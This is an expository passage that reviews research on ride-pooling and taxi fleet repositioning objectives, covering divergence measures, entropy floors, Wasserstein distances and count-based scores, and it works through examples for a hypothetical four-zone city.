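*Predictive Vehicle Repositioning for On-Demand Ride-Pooling Services* (Engelhardt, Mahmassani and Bogenberger, 2023) presents a method that optimises rides more directly, for a fleet that an operator controls. The method draws random sets of future requests from a forecast, simulates which ones the busy vehicles could serve, and sends idle vehicles to cover the rest. In a simulation of Chicago with 350 vehicles, it served 93% of requests, compared with about 50% when idle vehicles stayed where they were. Each decision took longer to compute than with simpler methods, but still only a few seconds.

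One reason to optimise a match between distributions despite such results is that pickup times are noisy. In Lyft's live tests, bonuses shortened them by 1.1%, or about three seconds if the average wait is five minutes. If the standard deviation is three minutes, a platform would need roughly 24,000 rides with the bonuses and 24,000 without them before the difference was twice its standard error. The true number is higher, because waits on the same evening tend to rise and fall together. Data on car positions, by contrast, arrive every few seconds.

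Outcomes can also take a long time to settle, as when Uber's drivers took about two months to adjust to higher fares. Recorded wait times also leave out riders who have stopped opening the app.

### Mixing outcome and distance

A designer can keep the outcome in the objective and add a distance from the target distribution to guide the search. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Order-dispatching via Order-Vehicle Distribution Matching* (2019) does this for a system that assigns requests to drivers. The system learns to choose requests that earn more in the long run, with a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the distributions of requests and free vehicles. The request distribution comes first in the divergence, so the penalty becomes infinite if a zone has requests but no free vehicles.

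In simulations based on DiDi data from three cities, the learning method with the KL term raised drivers' income by 4.9% to 6.5% compared with sending the nearest car. Without the KL term, the same method raised it by 3.0% to 4.7%. This shows that the term helped, because the comparison measured income and answered requests rather than the divergence itself.

The best weight for the KL term depended on how quickly demand moved, so a designer has to find it by measuring outcomes. In a small artificial city, the system answered the most requests with a weight of 0.05 when the centre of demand moved one square at a time, and with a weight of 0.5 when it moved four squares at a time.

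Jusup and colleagues add a minimum level of access in *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*. They control a fleet of 18,000 simulated taxis, each of which responds to the density of the whole fleet. Before rescaling, the reward in each period is

share of vehicles matched with riders − JS(available vehicles, demand),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term measures what happened, and the second measures how well the available vehicles were placed beforehand. Jusup and colleagues include both because they found that this made learning more stable and efficient.

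The two terms can conflict. In the four-zone city, abandoning zone 4 gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.036 nats, or 0.052 on this scale. Doing so would still raise the reward if it let six more of the 100 cars find riders. The matched share can also rise just because the fleet shrinks. With 60 riders, it can be at most 60% for a fleet of 100 cars, but it can reach 100% for a fleet of 60. The experiments avoid this problem by keeping the fleet size fixed.

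### How much access costs

To protect access, Jusup and colleagues require the available vehicles to be spread out enough to reach a minimum entropy. They call this spread a proxy for accessibility. They chose not to train on specific access measures because they worried that this would bias the system towards those measures.

They tested the system on five weeks of taxi data from Shenzhen, China. The simulation covers 4 p.m. to 10 p.m. in 20-minute steps, on a 25 by 25 grid of squares about 550 metres wide. Of the 625 squares, 154 are rivers, green spaces or other places where taxis don't operate. Riders wait at most five minutes, and a car can pick up only riders within about 850 metres.

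One version of the system assumes a simple rule for which cars find riders, and another learns one from simulated matches. Jusup and colleagues compared both versions with two standard linear programming methods and with leaving taxis where they were. Leaving taxis in place did surprisingly well, with about 70% of vehicles matched, and neither standard method beat it.

As the entropy floor rose, more squares had at least one available taxi, but all the other measures of service got worse. At a floor of 50% of the maximum entropy, the share of vehicles matched fell by less than 5% in the best version. The losses became large only when the required level of access was very high.

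This sounds like a cheap way to guarantee access, but the floor itself guarantees little. The maximum entropy for 471 usable squares is log 471, or 6.15. Half of that is 3.08, which a fleet could reach by dividing its available cars equally among 22 squares and leaving the other 449 empty. Even an 85% floor allows 283 empty squares. (The printed entropy formula omits a factor and would reward crowding, but the reported values fit the usual definition.)

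The simulated fleets were spread much more evenly than this because of how the system enforces the floor. It adds the logarithm of the margin above the floor to the reward, which pushes the fleet well past the minimum. The margins in the paper imply that the fleet trained with a 50% floor had roughly 91% of the maximum entropy, and the one with an 85% floor about 93%. Much of the access therefore came from the weight on this term, and a platform that copied the 50% floor but enforced it differently could get far less access.

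Spreading out the cars also helped when the forecast was wrong. Jusup and colleagues added 1,300 requests in four squares at the edge of the city, as if a concert had ended there. The fleets trained with a floor served 70% to 85% of them, while the standard methods and the unsteered taxis served 30% to 40%. The fleet trained without a floor did worst, because it had followed past demand closely and so had few cars nearby.

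A more direct floor would set a minimum number of cars for each zone. In the four-zone city, moving all of zone 4's cars to the other zones leaves 77% of the maximum entropy. That would satisfy a 75% entropy floor, but not a rule that requires a car in zone 4. However, the designer would have to choose a minimum for every zone and pay for cars that may be idle for much of the evening.

### Distances along real roads

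In *Approximation Models for Shared Mobility Rebalancing Under Structured Spatial Imbalance*, Fan, Chen and Gu (2026) show how much geography can matter. They used New York's for-hire vehicle trips from January 2026, divided among 263 taxi zones. For each day, they calculated the minimum total distance that empty cars would have to drive along the road network from drop-off locations to pickup locations. This total is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of drop-offs and pickups, multiplied by the number of trips.

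| Daily average | Whole city | Trips within Manhattan |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 648,000 | 164,000 |
| Total variation | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.372 km | 0.114 km |
| Distance per misplaced car | 9.8 km | 2.9 km |
| Minimum empty driving | 238,000 km | 17,000 km |

Total variation is almost the same for the two imbalances, but a misplaced car has to travel more than three times as far in the whole city. A platform that paid for reductions in total variation would pay no more for the longer move than for the shorter one.

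Calculating the exact distance for a large city takes a lot of computation, so Fan and colleagues also propose a shortcut. They multiply total variation by the sum of the service area's length and width, and by a constant estimated from earlier days. On days they hadn't used to estimate the constant, the typical error was 14% for the whole city and 30% for Manhattan. During a snowstorm it reached 51%. The shortcut may be good enough for planning, but it is least reliable on the unusual days when a platform most needs to know where its cars are.

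Fan and colleagues suggest that incentives which reduce total variation would reduce empty driving in proportion. In their simulations, however, empty driving distance grew with total variation to the power 0.8, so halving total variation would reduce empty driving by about 43% rather than 50%.

The New York figures are a benchmark, not a test of incentives, because nobody moves these cars centrally. They also come from daily totals, so a zone that loses 1,000 cars in the morning and gets them back in the evening shows no imbalance, even though riders may have had trouble finding a car at noon. The Wasserstein distance measures how far cars have to drive, which is a proxy for how long riders wait. It can still favour leaving a remote zone empty, so it doesn't replace a floor.

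### Counting cars and requests

A designer who compares shares can't tell a shortage of cars from a poor distribution of them. In the New York data used by Xu and colleagues, there were 521 requests and an estimated 278 free taxis during two minutes of one January morning in 2015. Adding up the shortages in each small zone gives 338 requests without a local taxi. With only 278 taxis, at least 243 requests would have gone unserved wherever the taxis were, so better positions could have helped with at most 95.

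Designers use shares anyway because comparing them avoids having to estimate how many vehicles a given number of requests needs. Engelhardt and colleagues point out that this number is hard to determine when riders share vehicles.

Ma and Koutsopoulos (2020), in *Near-on-Demand Mobility. The Benefits of User Flexibility for Ride-Pooling Services*, base their objective on the number of cars sent to each zone. They calculate the probability that each zone will receive at least that many requests, and multiply these probabilities together. They want this product to be high and the cars' total travel distance to be low, and they set a maximum distance for each move. Usually no plan is best on both aims, so at each step they send the nearest available car to the zone where it is most likely to find a request.

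Suppose a busy zone will receive an average of four requests in the next 15 minutes and a quiet zone an average of one, and that requests arrive independently. The first car in the busy zone has a 98% chance of finding a request, the second 91%, the third 76% and the fourth 57%. The first car in the quiet zone has a 63% chance. With four cars, the method therefore sends three to the busy zone and one to the quiet zone.

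This is a sensible way to place a fixed number of cars but would be a poor way to choose the number. The score is the chance that every *car* finds a rider, so it is nearly perfect if ten cars serve a city with 1,000 requests, and adding cars can only lower it. A count of unserved requests avoids this problem, because another car can reduce the count but never increase it.

### Measures that nobody optimises

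Whatever the objective, designers can better judge the results if they leave some measure of the real aim out of it. Engelhardt and colleagues capped waits at six minutes but did not reward their method for shortening them further. The method still produced the shortest average waits in every test. This is stronger evidence that it helps riders than its lead in requests served, which it was designed to maximise.

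A measure like this stays independent only if the platform doesn't use it to choose the winning scheme. If it does, the platform needs wait times from new rides to estimate how good that scheme is.

The platform can use the same measure to decide when to stop raising the bonus. In the two-zone city with the faulty forecast, it could raise the bonus one dollar at a time, check waits after each step, and stop once they began to get longer, just after $2. Unlike the theoretical stopping rule, this doesn't require the platform to know how wrong its forecast is. But each step may take tens of thousands of rides to evaluate. Waits also change very little near the best split, so the platform would probably go slightly too far before it noticed.

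Platforms in the European Union may not be able to prevent gaming by keeping their payment rules secret, because a directive on platform work requires them to tell workers the main parameters of automated decisions. Member states have until December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated what drivers might do with this information. They used large language models as drivers trying to maximise their income, and offered them payments to move to other zones.

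In a simulation of Manhattan, the 500 drivers declined about 80% of these offers when they didn't know the rules and 25% when they did. Disclosing the rules had no effect on profit when the platform chose moves using a demand forecast, but it reduced profit by 3.7% when the platform sent drivers to places where it had just lost requests. Disclosure therefore needn't lead to gaming, although these simulated drivers had no memory from one decision to the next, so they couldn't learn the kind of scheme that the bike riders in New York used.

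### A new objective for the four-zone city

Several of these remedies fit into one objective. Suppose the four zones cover 2, 4, 8 and 16 km², and their centres lie in a row, with gaps of 2, 2.5 and 3.5 km. Over a five-hour evening, the city gets 1,000 requests, divided 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% as before. The platform minimises

5 × (kilometres driven to pick up riders) + (kilometres of other empty driving),

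with at least eight free cars in every zone. Pickups count five times as much because a rider is waiting. The platform estimates them with the earlier square-root formula, which uses the number of free cars in each zone. Eight cars in zone 4 keep the average pickup there to about 700 metres.

The table applies this objective to several earlier cases. Empty driving includes the distance drivers travel from where they would be without bonuses, but not their trips home.

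| Case | Free cars in zones 1 to 4 | KL(P\|\|Q) | New score (lower is better) | Meets the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonuses | 55, 30, 10, 5 | 0.071 | 1,359 | no |
| Edge left with five cars | 42, 32, 21, 5 | 0.017 | 1,293 | no |
| Tolls send half the drivers home | 20, 15, 10, 5 | 0 | 1,598 | no |
| Matched, but 20 cars an hour cross the city empty | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0 | 2,015 | yes |
| Matched to demand | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0 | 1,215 | yes |
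| Best under the new objective | 38, 28, 21, 13 | 0.006 | 1,208 | yes |

Three of these cases have a KL divergence of zero, but the new scores range from 1,215 to 2,015. The tolls now worsen the score because there are fewer cars, and the pointless trips across the city count as empty driving. The floor rules out leaving only five cars at the edge.

The original target was good for this city. Matching demand scores within 1% of the best plan, because the shorter pickups under the two-thirds law don't justify moving so many cars. With 5,000 requests in the evening, the cars' starting positions would matter less. The best plan would then be about 28, 28, 25 and 19 cars, and matching demand would score about 4% worse.

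The new objective still depends on a demand forecast. If riders at the edge have given up on the service, the platform will underestimate their demand and give their waits too little weight in the score. The floor limits the damage and keeps enough cars there for the platform to notice if riders come back.

The score doesn't include drivers' earnings either, so a toll and a bonus that produce the same positions count as equally good. The platform still needs to predict how drivers will respond, and to charge for moves that worsen the score so that nobody profits from creating a shortage.

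Drivers who decline requests are a more immediate problem, because the formula counts them as free cars. With ten cars in zone 4, it predicts an average pickup of about 630 metres, which takes a minute or two to drive. If riders there usually wait ten minutes, the drivers may be turning down requests, or demand may be much higher than the forecast. The platform can tell which by checking how many offers drivers declined.
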